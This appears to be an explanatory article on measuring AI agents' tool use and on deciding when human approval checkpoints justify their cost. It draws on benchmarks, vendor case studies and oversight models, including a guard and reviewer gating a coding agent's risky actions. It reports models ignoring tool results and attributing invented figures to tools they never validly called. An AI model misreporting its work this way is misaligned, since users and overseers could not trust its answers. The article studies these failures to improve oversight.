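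A simple error counter would have missed all this because the calculator returned its errors as ordinary text. The example's log recorded only the number of calls and their duration. To measure an error rate, a team has to make its tools report failures in a form the harness can detect.

The call durations in that log are also misleading. Each call took around a ten-thousandth of a second, while the problems took 6.4 seconds on average and the acidity problem took 14.6. Nearly all of that time went to running the model, which has to process the whole exchange again after every call. Running time per tool helps find a slow database or an overloaded service, but a fast tool can still slow an agent down if the agent needs eight attempts to use it.

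The number of tokens a tool returns shows how much of the context window its output fills. Anthropic limits tool responses in Claude Code, its coding agent, to 25,000 tokens by default. But a tool that returns less per call can use more tokens overall if the agent has to call it again for the missing part. Counting tokens per completed request is safer because it includes these repeat calls.

### Whether the agent chose the right tool

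To measure tool selection, a team needs requests labelled with the tool the agent should call. GitHub's *Measuring what matters* describes such a test for the tools that connect language models to its service. Models often confused two of these tools, `list_issues` and `search_issues`. In GitHub's invented example, each tool is the right choice for ten requests, and the model picks the wrong one three times.

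| Tool the request needs | Model called `search_issues` | Model called `list_issues` |
|---|---|---|
| `search_issues` | 7 | 3 |
| `list_issues` | 0 | 10 |

Precision is the share of a tool's calls that were appropriate. For `list_issues` it is 10/13, or 0.77, because three of its thirteen calls should have gone to `search_issues`. Recall is the share of requests needing a tool for which the model called that tool. For `search_issues` it is 7/10, or 0.70. Low precision suggests that a tool's description is too broad, and low recall suggests that the model doesn't recognise when to use the tool. The table also shows which tool the model picked instead, so the team knows which two descriptions to make more distinct.

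GitHub also checks whether the model invented input names, left out required inputs or supplied the wrong values. Even a perfect score on these checks doesn't guarantee a correct answer. One test request is for the number of issues users created during April 2025, but the expected call contains only a start date. A model that makes exactly this call can still count issues from May.

GitHub acknowledges that a couple of examples per tool are too few and that its test covers only single calls. A longer task can often be done well in several ways. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises against requiring a fixed sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. The shop would do better to check which order its agent refunded than whether the agent read the policy first.

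### Whether the answer used the result

An agent can call the right tool with the right inputs and then ignore the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models for this on 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 tasks, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that differed from what the model might plausibly remember. For example, if the tool returned an unexpected share price and the model answered with a different one, the model had not used the result. The other 250 tasks needed no tool. A rule-based program and two judge models labelled every trace by majority vote.

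| Model | Used the result properly | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Called a tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0.40% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% |
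| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% |

Most models failed mainly by not calling the tool, and usually used the result once they had it. But Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result in 38% of the tasks in which it made a call, and neither a call count nor an error rate would have revealed this. Final answers can also be misleading, since some of those from glm-4-9b attributed plausible figures to a tool even though the model made no valid calls.

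Soni also reports an 89-point gap in accuracy between Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on the tasks that needed no tool. The scoring counts every response with an unneeded call as a failure, even if the answer is correct, so the gap mostly repeats the last column of the table and is a poor measure of how often the models answered correctly.

The three raters agreed reasonably well on the labels overall (0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but less well in finance (0.51). A bigger limitation is that the benchmark rewards trust in the tool. A model that doubts an implausible share price is marked as failing, but the refund agent should ignore some of what it finds in the staff chat. Agents also seem most fragile when handling tool results. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed different stages of tool use for seven models, including the tool definitions, the user's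 request and the tool's output, and found that disturbed outputs did the most damage.

### Marginal tool utility and tool efficiency

None of these figures measures how much a call contributed to the result. *Eta Given Delta*, which Nyx Iskandar and Perla Gamez of the company Foam published in July 2026, proposes one that does. The marginal tool utility of a call is the change it makes to the chance of solving the task:

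Δᵢ = P(solved, given calls 1 to i) − P(solved, given calls 1 to i − 1)

The formula for tool efficiency is then:

η = (number of calls with Δᵢ > 0) / (total number of calls)

Suppose the refund agent starts with a 5% chance of settling the grinder complaint correctly. Searching the orders raises it to 60%, reading the policy raises it to 85%, and a stray remark in the staff chat lowers it to 80%. The calls' utilities are +0.55, +0.25 and −0.05, and their efficiency is two thirds.

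A trace does not show these chances. A team could estimate them by restarting the agent many times from just before and just after each call, but this would be expensive. The paper's largest set of traces contains 204 calls, and 50 restarts from each point would take more than 10,000 runs. Iskandar and Gamez instead used GPT-5.4 to judge each call. They gave it the call, its result and the trace before and after the call, and it labelled the utility as positive or non-positive, with a confidence score and a short reason.

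The paper tested the method on 25 debugging tasks from the APEX-SWE benchmark. Besides basic tools for editing files and running commands, the agent could read system logs, developers' chat messages, and tickets describing bugs and features. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted the tasks with all three sources, with only the logs, and with none, for a total of 150 runs. The paper mentions that a second round gave consistent pass rates.

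| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed with logs, chat and tickets | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Tasks passed with logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Tasks passed with none of the three | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Useful minus useless calls, logs | 52 − 27 = +25 | 26 − 21 = +5 |
| Useful minus useless calls, chat | 7 − 42 = −35 | 3 − 20 = −17 |
| Useful minus useless calls, tickets | 23 − 53 = −30 | 3 − 31 = −28 |
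| Mean tool efficiency with all three | 0.359 | 0.367 |
| Mean tool efficiency with logs only | 0.720 | 0.593 |

The scores are consistent with the pass rates. Logs have a positive score, and both agents passed fewer tasks without them. Chat and tickets have negative scores, and removing them did not visibly lower the pass rates. According to the judge, log calls helped when they exposed the exact error, while chat and tickets often distracted the agent with irrelevant discussion.

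The paper, however, treats the number of useful calls minus the number of useless ones as the sum of the calls' utilities, and the two can have opposite signs. Suppose the refund agent searches the staff chat four times. One search finds the warning about weak lids and raises the chance of a correct outcome by 0.70, and the other three change nothing. The utilities add up to +0.70, but the paper's method scores the tool at 1 − 3 = −2 and classes it as not useful. A tool could also get a positive score with three calls that each add 0.01 and one that subtracts 0.50, although its utilities add up to −0.47. The method is therefore a very poor guide to tools that rarely matter but sometimes matter a great deal.

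The count also grows with the number of calls. The chat's score of −35 means that GPT-5.3-Codex searched it often and usually got nothing from it, not that the chat did more harm than the tickets, which scored −30. The judge found 14% of the chat calls useful, compared with 30% of the ticket calls.

Tool efficiency rose because the average no longer included the chat and ticket calls, most of which the judge had labelled useless. Neither agent became noticeably better at using the logs. The share of log calls that were useful went from 66% with all three sources to 67% with the logs alone for GPT-5.3-Codex, and from 55% to 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.3-Codex, removing the chat and ticket sources also removed 30 calls that the judge had considered useful.

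The ablation gives only weak support. Iskandar and Gamez removed chat and tickets together, so the pass rates can't show whether either one is useful by itself. The two agents together passed 18 of 50 runs with the logs and 11 of 50 without them. If the runs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The judge also hasn't been tested against restarts, and it is instructed to label a call positive only when the call "clearly" helps, which biases the scores downward.

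The study covers only tools that read information, so its results can't be applied directly to `pay_refund`. Foam employed both authors and funded all the work, which is another reason to want an independent replication. The judge's reasons may be more useful to a team than its scores. For example, they show that malformed and empty queries wasted many steps, and a developer can fix those queries without deciding whether the tool should exist.

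### Anthropic's improvement loop

Anthropic describes a procedure for using traces to improve tools, which starts with realistic tasks whose outcome a program or a judge model can check. In a good task, a customer reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and work out whether the fault affected anyone else. A request to search the payment logs for a given customer number is too easy, because it tells the agent what to do.

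The tasks should include some for which the agent shouldn't use a particular tool. While developing web search for Claude, Anthropic tested questions that needed a search, such as what the weather was, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. If every question had needed a search, an agent that always searched would have scored perfectly.

The team then runs the agent on every task, records the metrics and reads the traces. The agent writes feedback on the tools as it works, but Anthropic warns that what it leaves out may matter more. After launching web search, Anthropic noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description.

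Sometimes the traces reveal errors in the test itself. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grading program rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". It scored 95% after Anthropic fixed such errors and gave the agent a less restrictive harness. A team that trusted the first score might have spent weeks rewriting tools that already worked.

Next, a developer pastes the traces into Claude Code, which rewrites the tools, and the team runs the tasks again. After several rounds, the tools may suit those tasks rather than the work in general. Anthropic therefore kept a separate set of tasks only for testing. It reports further gains on this held-out set over tools that its own researchers had written for the workplace services Slack and Asana. A held-out set loses some of its value each time a team uses it to choose between versions, so the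 shop would need to add new requests from time to time.

### Choosing a change

Deleting a tool is the hardest change to justify from traces alone, because traces can't show what the agent would have done without it. Low call counts and poor utility scores can suggest which tools to remove in an ablation, but the decision to delete a tool should be based on the ablation's results.

Merging tools makes sense when the agent keeps calling them in the same order. Anthropic suggests replacing separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event with one that finds a free time and books the meeting. This saves calls, but it combines reading with writing. If a person has to approve the booking, they must do so before the call, without knowing which time the tool will choose. The shop could safely merge its order search with its policy search, but it should keep `pay_refund` separate.

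Rewriting a tool's description takes less work, and it's the natural response when an agent confuses tools or sends malformed inputs. Anthropic recommends explaining a tool as one would to a new colleague and choosing precise input names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. Examples can help where a description isn't enough, for example, when a ticketing tool's definition allows any text as a due date but the system behind it accepts only one format. In Anthropic's internal tests on tools with complicated inputs, adding sample calls to the definitions raised accuracy from 72% to 90%.

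When a tool returns too much text, a developer can add filters, split the result into pages or cut it off with a note on how to narrow the search. The agent can also write a short program that calls the tools and passes only the final result to the model. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent has to find employees who exceeded their travel budget. The program adds up more than 2,000 expense items, and the model sees only the two or three names. On complex research tasks, this method reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. It works better for totaling and filtering than for questions where the model has to weigh every item itself.

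### Loading tools on demand

The remaining option is to keep a tool but load its definition only on demand. In Anthropic's version, released in November 2025, the model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few tools that it uses all the time. When it searches for "github", for example, the harness loads the definitions of the matching tools. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cut the initial context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, but its figures come to 89%.

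Accuracy also rose in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, and it was promoting its own product. The smaller gain for Opus 4.5 could mean that newer models cope better with long tool lists, or that Opus 4.5 had less room to improve. Anthropic recommends the method for ten or more tools or for definitions that exceed 10,000 tokens. The refund agent has four tools with short definitions, so a search step would only slow it down.

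Cursor's *dynamic context discovery* describes a similar method in a code editor. Cursor ran a live A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. In runs that called a tool through the Model Context Protocol, on-demand loading reduced total tokens by 46.9%, though the reduction varied widely with the number of tool services users had installed. Restricting the comparison to those runs is a weakness, because the two groups of runs may have involved different kinds of work if the new version changed how often agents called such tools.

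The saving can also shrink during a long conversation. A reply in *What do your attached MCP servers actually cost you in tokens*, a thread on Cursor's forum, notes that definitions and results can stay in the history after the agent loads them. An agent that gradually loads thirty tools may end up with almost as full a context as one that started with them.

### Two cases from GitHub

GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes replacing the specialised code-exploration tools of Copilot code review, an agent that reads a proposed code change and comments on likely faults. The agent was given three tools that another Copilot product already used: `glob` for finding files, `grep` for searching text and `view` for reading. In tests on past examples, reviews became more expensive and the agent made fewer useful comments, but comparing the toolsets could not explain why.

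The traces showed the agent searching broadly, guessing at file locations, opening large files and then searching for whatever it found in them. The instructions that came with the tools suited a general coding assistant, which may need to understand a whole project before editing it. A reviewer normally starts from the change and looks for specific evidence, such as other code that calls an altered function.

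GitHub rewrote the instructions accordingly. The agent now had to form a question from the change, find candidate files with `glob` and `grep`, and open only the relevant lines with `view`. If a search failed, it was to try one simpler search, and if a file location was wrong, it was to look the file up instead of guessing again. In live use, the average review cost about 20% less than in the control group. The agent made about as many calls as before but directed more of them at relevant code, so the call count would not have shown the improvement.

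GitHub says review quality stayed the same, but describes the evidence more cautiously, as showing no sign of a problem serious enough to block the release. Similar instructions didn't bring the same benefit in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, which does a wider range of work and often explores as part of that work. A description that works for one agent therefore needs testing again in another, even if the tools are identical.

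In GitHub's Copilot CLI, the main agent can delegate parts of a task to helper agents, which it calls much like tools. GitHub used language models to review complete traces and found that the main agent was delegating jobs it could have done itself. A helper would search the code for information the main agent already had, or look for files in the wrong place, while the main agent waited. GitHub changed the agent's rules so that it handles focused tasks directly, delegates broad or independent ones, and keeps working while the helpers run.

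After tests on past examples, GitHub ran a live A/B test. Tool failures per session fell by 23% overall, with search failures down 27% and edit failures down 18%. Waiting time fell by 3% at the 75th percentile and 5% at the 95th. GitHub found no loss of quality, but it doesn't say which quality measures it used or how many users the test included.

Failures per session can fall without individual calls becoming more reliable. If the agent makes 23% fewer calls and the same share fail, failures per session also drop by 23%. GitHub doesn't report the number of calls, but it attributes the drop to the agent avoiding unnecessary and failure-prone work. Users benefit either way, but a team looking for faulty tools would need the error rate per call.

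### What a live test adds

A trace covers only one version of an agent and normally ends with the agent's last message. A live A/B test compares two versions fairly, because random assignment makes the two groups of users similar, and it can also follow what people do afterwards. For code reviews, GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes tracking whether developers fix flagged problems before merging the code, which a trace of the review does not show.

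The shop could assign customers at random to the old or new toolset, then compare how long they waited and how many wrote again within a week. Anthropic points out that such tests take days or weeks, need enough users and reveal little about why a result changed. The test would also involve real money, unlike an ablation with a dummy payment provider.

These measures would still miss the mistaken €129 refund. A customer who receives too much money has little reason to complain, so an overly generous agent may look better in the live test than a correct one. To find such mistakes, an employee would have to check a random sample of refunds from both groups, which would also show how often refunds are wrong.

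## Calculating when a checkpoint is worth its cost

Once an employee has checked a random sample of refunds, the shop knows roughly how often the agent proposes a wrong one. The shop can then work out whether an approval step before payment would save more than it costs.

Let p be the probability that a proposed refund is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong one goes out. Without a checkpoint, the expected loss per refund is p × L. A reviewer rejects or corrects only some of the wrong proposals, and that share is the detection rate, d. With a checkpoint, the expected loss is (1 − d) × p × L, so the review reduces the expected loss by d × p × L.

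The review takes some of the employee's time (c) and makes the customer wait (w). The employee may also reject refunds that were correct. If she does this to a share f of the correct proposals, and each one costs the shop R in follow-up work and lost goodwill, the expected cost is (1 − p) × f × R. The review is worth doing when:

p × L × d > c + w + (1 − p) × f × R

L is the loss, not the size of the payment. In the mistaken €129 refund, the customer was owed €84, so if she considers the matter settled, the shop has lost €45. L also depends on how much the shop can recover afterwards, which is nothing if the action is irreversible. If half of all customers return an overpayment when asked, L is about half as large, plus the cost of asking.

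The left side is a product, so a checkpoint is useless if any of the three factors is close to zero. For example, if the approval screen shows only an order number and an amount, the detection rate for a wrongly chosen order is near zero, and the review wastes time no matter how large the refund is.

### A day of refunds

Suppose the shop opens an American branch, where the agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day (all figures in this example are invented). Of these refunds, 2% are wrong, and each wrong one loses the shop $150 on average. Employees catch 60% of the wrong proposals. A review takes an employee two minutes, which costs $1.33 at $40 an hour. For simplicity, the calculation first leaves out delays and correct refunds that employees reject by mistake.

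| What employees review | Possible loss | Loss prevented | Cost of reviews | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 refunds, 60% detection | $3,000 | $1,800 | $1,333 | +$467 |
| The 50 largest, 60% detection | $1,350 | $810 | $67 | +$743 |
| All 1,000 refunds, 40% detection | $3,000 | $1,200 | $1,333 | −$133 |

The second row assumes that 3% of the 50 largest refunds are wrong and that each wrong refund loses $900 on average. Reviewing one of these 50 saves $16.20, about twelve times the cost of the review. The other 950 refunds account for more than half of the possible loss, but it is divided among so many refunds that each review saves only about $1.04. Reviewing them loses $277 a day, which is the difference between the first two rows.

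In the third row, employees who have to review all 1,000 refunds become less careful, and their detection rate falls to 40%. Reviewing everything breaks even at 44%, so the shop would be better off with no checkpoint than with one that covers every refund. Reviewing only the 50 largest refunds breaks even at 5%, so the shop can justify checking those without knowing much about its reviewers.

The shop should review refunds in order of expected saving, from largest to smallest, and stop when the next review would save less than it costs. The best number of reviews may be more or fewer than fifty. If 2% of refunds are errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, the shop should stop when the possible loss drops to about $111.

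Broad review looks worse when the costs left out so far are included. If employees also rejected 1% of the correct refunds, each rejection cost $20, and each wait for review cost the shop 10 cents, reviewing all 1,000 refunds would net about $171 a day instead of $467. Reviewing only the 50 largest would still net $729.

### Chow's reject option

An earlier form of the rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) looked for the best possible recognition system by assigning weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, where the machine gives no answer. In what became known as Chow's rule, an error has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a penalty of c, and the machine should reject whenever the probability of its best answer is no higher than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible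 answers and c = 0.2. The machine answers only if the probability of its best answer is above 80%, and it makes no difference whether that probability is 88% or 96%.

The shop doesn't need an exact error rate either. It only needs to know whether the rate is above or below the threshold. For the 50 largest refunds, the threshold is about 0.25%, so review is worthwhile whether 1% or 5% of them are wrong.

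*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a version of Chow's rule for losses of any size, in which the machine rejects when the expected loss is at least as high as the cost of rejecting. For a refund, this means sending it to a reviewer when p × L ≥ c. The checkpoint rule is the same if the reviewer is perfect, meaning she catches every mistake, never rejects a correct refund and keeps nobody waiting. With the shop's average figures, a perfect reviewer would be worth the $1.33 per review if more than 0.9% of refunds were wrong. Since real employees catch only 60% of mistakes, the threshold is about 1.5%.

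Each further rejection removes less error than the one before. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes this pattern for Chow's trade-off. The shop's refunds follow it too. Reviewing only the 50 largest prevents 45% of the loss that reviewing all of them would prevent, with 5% of the reviews.

### Learning to defer

In Chow's setting, a rejection has a fixed cost no matter what happens to the case next. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced that cost with the expected cost of the human expert's own decision. If all errors are equally bad, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine. If asking the expert also costs c, it should defer only when:

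P(machine is wrong) − P(expert is wrong) > c

The checkpoint rule follows from this inequality. The agent is wrong with probability p. The reviewer lets through (1 − d) × p of those errors and adds f × (1 − p) of her own by rejecting correct proposals. The difference between the agent's errors and hers is:

p − (1 − d) × p − f × (1 − p) = d × p − f × (1 − p)

The review is worthwhile if this exceeds c. That condition is the rule from the start of the section when every mistake causes a loss of 1 and there is no delay.

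The derivation treats the reviewer as an expert with known error rates. However, Mozannar and Sontag's expert decides the case herself, while a reviewer sees the agent's proposal first and may go along with it. The reviewer's detection rate therefore has to come from tests in which people review proposals, not from how well she would handle refunds on her own.

The expert may, however, have information the machine doesn't. An employee might remember that this customer asked for a refund last week, or she could phone the customer. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this makes it harder to decide when to defer, because the machine has to estimate the value of information it doesn't have.

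They also show why training the machine first and deciding afterwards what to pass on can be a mistake. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained on all the cases does badly on both groups. Training it to focus on the smaller group and leaving the larger one to the expert would work better. Similarly, the shop's employees might nearly always notice a wrong order number but often miss a misread policy. Its developers should then work on how the agent handles policies, even if wrong order numbers are more common.

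*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends deferral to several experts, each with its own cost, and some of them may be other models. Adding a model can change whether human review is worth its cost. Suppose a second model checks every refund at one cent each and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, leaving 14 a day instead of 20. If employees then reviewed all 1,000 refunds and caught 60% of the remaining mistakes, they would prevent $1,260 of losses at a cost of $1,333. Full human review would then lose money, although the 50 largest refunds would probably still be worth reviewing by hand.

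### When the error rate is uncertain

Chow derived the trade-off between errors and rejections assuming that the probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems they usually aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A shop could likewise estimate separate error rates for damaged goods, late deliveries and double charges instead of relying on the agent's stated confidence.

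Small samples make these estimates very rough. If an employee checks 200 refunds and finds 4 wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Reviewing an average refund saves 50 cents at the lower end and about $4.50 at the upper end. The break-even error rate of 1.5% falls within that interval, so the sample is too small to show whether the shop should review every refund. It is more than enough to justify reviewing the largest refunds, if their error rate is at least similar.

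Rare disasters are a more serious problem because the record may contain no failures. Suppose the branch also lets an agent pay suppliers, and its first 1,000 payments are all correct. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only failure rates above 0.3%. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

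Now the agent proposes a payment of $1 million, which the shop would lose entirely if it went to the wrong account. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the expected loss is $3,000, and a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes prevents $1,800 of it. That is far more than the $100 a careful review might cost, so the clean record doesn't justify removing the checkpoint.

The true failure rate may be far below 0.3%, but the shop can't tell from 1,000 runs. The $100 review would be a waste of money only if the rate were below about 0.017%, and the shop would need around 18,000 runs without a failure to establish that at the same level of confidence. If the loss were $150 instead of $1 million, the same 1,000 clean runs would be enough to show that a $1.33 review isn't worth it, because the expected loss would be at most 45 cents.

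The bound also assumes that the past runs resemble the next one. A thousand payments of a few hundred dollars may be poor evidence about a million-dollar payment, which could involve an unfamiliar supplier or a new kind of contract. If the team changes the model, instructions or toolset, the old runs become weaker evidence. Someone also needs to have checked that the past runs were correct, since the traces alone don't show this.

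A record of good outcomes is especially misleading if the checkpoint was already in place. If a reviewer stopped three wrong payments out of the 1,000 the agent proposed, all the payments that went out may have been fine, but the agent still made three errors. The shop should count errors in the agent's proposals as they were before anyone corrected them.

Expected loss can also understate the value of review. A shop that would go bankrupt after losing $1 million should be willing to pay more than the expected loss to prevent that outcome, as people do when they buy insurance.

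### One check at the end or several on the way

A refund takes a few steps, but many agent tasks take dozens. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). A person can check the result at the end or stop the agent along the way.

Suppose a mistake in a ten-step run spoils every later step, so the agent has to redo everything from that point. With one check at the end, the agent redoes an average of 2.4 steps per run, ignoring any mistakes it makes the second time. Adding a check after step five reduces this to 1.4 steps, and checking after every step reduces it to 0.5. If a step takes 20 seconds and a check takes 15, the check after step five is just worth adding, because it saves about 20 seconds. The other eight checks would take 120 seconds in total and save less than 20, so they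 aren't worth adding.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) modeled this trade-off in *When Should Users Check?*, based on how people deal with an agent's mistakes. They first watched eight people supervise agents, including Manus and ChatGPT Agent, on five tasks such as planning a trip and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check. One complaint about checking every step was that doing the work oneself would be easier.

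Participants nearly always checked the final result first and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem. They then told the agent how to correct the first mistake and waited while it redid the rest of the work. A common mistake was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and the screen. In one case, the list showed a click on July 4th as the start date of a trip but the screenshot showed July 9th, so a reviewer who read only the list would have approved it.

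The model gives each part of the sequence a time. Let V(k) be the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified everything up to step k. If the last verified step is i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time is:

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake is at step m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

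The sum covers every step m between the two checks. The first term is the time the user always spends on the check. If she finds no mistake, the agent carries on from step j. Otherwise, she examines the steps one by one until she finds the mistake, then explains it, and the agent redoes the work from there. A computer can find the best places for the checks by starting from the last step, where there is always a check, and working backwards.

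Checks should be closer together when steps are unreliable or slow to repeat, and further apart when confirmations are slow. Each step can have its own probability of success, which a team could estimate from traces. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating them after each success or failure, so that checks become rarer as the agent proves reliable. They did not test this updating with users, and it would be easy to get wrong, because a mistake that the user overlooks would count as a success and lead to fewer checks.

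### What the user study found

The same researchers then tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. The researchers controlled the agent's speed and mistakes. Each person supervised each kind of task twice, once with checks placed by the model and once with a single check at the end.

| Task | Steps | Success per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
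|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Tasks took an average of 264.7 seconds with a check at the end and 228.9 seconds with intermediate checks, or 13.5% less. With intermediate checks, participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to review. They also spent less time on diagnosis and on waiting for repeats. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and seven the check at the end.

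Almost all of the time saved by intermediate checks came from catching early mistakes. The checks cut total time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. The model predicts this pattern, since a late mistake leaves little work to redo.

The overall saving of 13.5% depends on the mix of mistakes the researchers chose. Every task in the comparison contained a mistake, but at the success rates in the table, about a third of runs would have none. Intermediate checks can only add time to those runs, so leaving them out probably overstates the saving. The placement of the mistakes may understate it, because the researchers spread them over early, middle and late steps, whereas the first mistake is most likely to come early if every step is equally risky. In the shopping task, nearly two thirds of the runs that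 go wrong would do so in the first half. A team's own agent will probably produce a different saving, and possibly none if it rarely errs.

The study also measured the time until the task was finished, which includes waiting as well as the user's work. Users spent 78% of that time waiting for the agent, 13% confirming and 9% diagnosing. Someone who watches the agent work will be glad to finish 36 seconds sooner, but someone who could do other things in the meantime may prefer one interruption to three, even if the task takes longer. A company that pays its reviewers by the hour would care most about the time they spend confirming and diagnosing.

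The model also leaves out the detection rate, since it treats every check as perfect. In the earlier observations, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they saw that the result was odd but didn't find where it went wrong, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

The model's greatest limitation for risky actions is that it considers only time. It assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong, which isn't true of a payment or an email. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest further work on mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent seems. The refund agent reads orders and policies before it pays, and it can easily repeat those steps. One checkpoint immediately before `pay_refund` can catch mistakes from any of the earlier steps while they are still harmless. In a longer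 task with several payments, there would be reason to check before each one, even where the model doesn't justify a checkpoint.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Delays grow steeply when reviewers are busy. An employee who averages two minutes per review can handle 30 an hour. If requests arrived exactly two minutes apart and each review took exactly two minutes, nobody would wait. But requests arrive in clusters and some reviews take longer, so a queue builds up even if the employee has enough time overall.

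For one reviewer with random arrivals and random review times, the standard formula for the mean time from request to decision is 60 / (30 − λ) minutes, where λ is the number of requests per hour.

| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Requests per hour | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 24 | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 27 | 20 minutes |
| 95% | 28.5 | 40 minutes |

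The review itself takes two of those minutes. When the employee goes from being busy 80% of the time to 95%, they handle fewer than five extra requests an hour, but customers wait four times as long. A manager who looks only at how busy the employee is might consider 95% ideal.

Reviewing all 1,000 refunds takes just over 33 hours of work a day. Five employees on eight-hour shifts could do it and would be busy 83% of the time. If each had a separate list, a refund would take 12 minutes on average, including the wait. With one shared list, it would take about three and a half minutes, because no request would wait behind a slow case while another employee was free.

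But five employees cost $1,600 a day. The earlier figure of $1,333 counted only the minutes they spend reviewing. Unless they can do other work between requests, the shop gains $200 from reviewing everything, down from $467. If only the 50 largest refunds were reviewed, one employee would be busy for 100 minutes a day, and a refund arriving at a random moment during her shift would take about two and a half minutes, including any wait.

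The system also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. If the harness approves them automatically after ten minutes, many payments will go through without review in a busy hour. If it rejects them or keeps holding them, customers will have payments refused or delayed because the reviewers are behind.

### Reviewers who tire

In the third row of the refund table, detection is assumed to fall when employees review more, as it would with approval fatigue. Two recent papers include this kind of decline in their models, but neither measured it in people.

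*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that assigns each image to either a person or a model for classification. It takes into account how many images the person has already handled. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. FALCON must also keep the person's share of the images within a set range. It was more accurate than methods that assume human accuracy stays constant, when both left the same share of images to the person.

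The researchers based the shape of the curve on psychological studies of mental fatigue, but the formula generated all the "human" answers in their experiments. The simulated reviewer's accuracy depends only on how many images she has seen, not on how hard the next one is. She recovers overnight but not during a break. The experiments therefore show that a system can exploit a decline it has been trained to expect, but not how quickly real reviewers' accuracy declines or whether it follows the same curve when they review refunds.

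In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) credits FALCON with the idea of a reviewer who tires and applies it to approving a coding agent's actions. The paper uses 125 actions, many chosen to be difficult, such as deploying code to a test server or running a disguised command that deletes files. A language model, helped by fixed rules for the clear cases, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer.

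Turan first set a penalty of 50 for letting a forbidden action through and 1 for asking a person about a safe one, leaving out reviewer fatigue. Asking then gives a lower expected penalty for any action with more than a 2% chance of being forbidden. The policy with the lowest expected penalty therefore sent almost everything to the reviewer. Turan acknowledges that this result depends on the 50-to-1 ratio. It also depends on the guard, which couldn't separate safe actions from dangerous ones in these difficult cases well enough to let a substantial share through.

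The picture changes when the reviewer can tire. In Turan's formula, her reliability after ℓ reviews is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in her first C reviews, where C is her capacity. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, she catches 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. For each of three capacities, Turan found the share of actions to escalate that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

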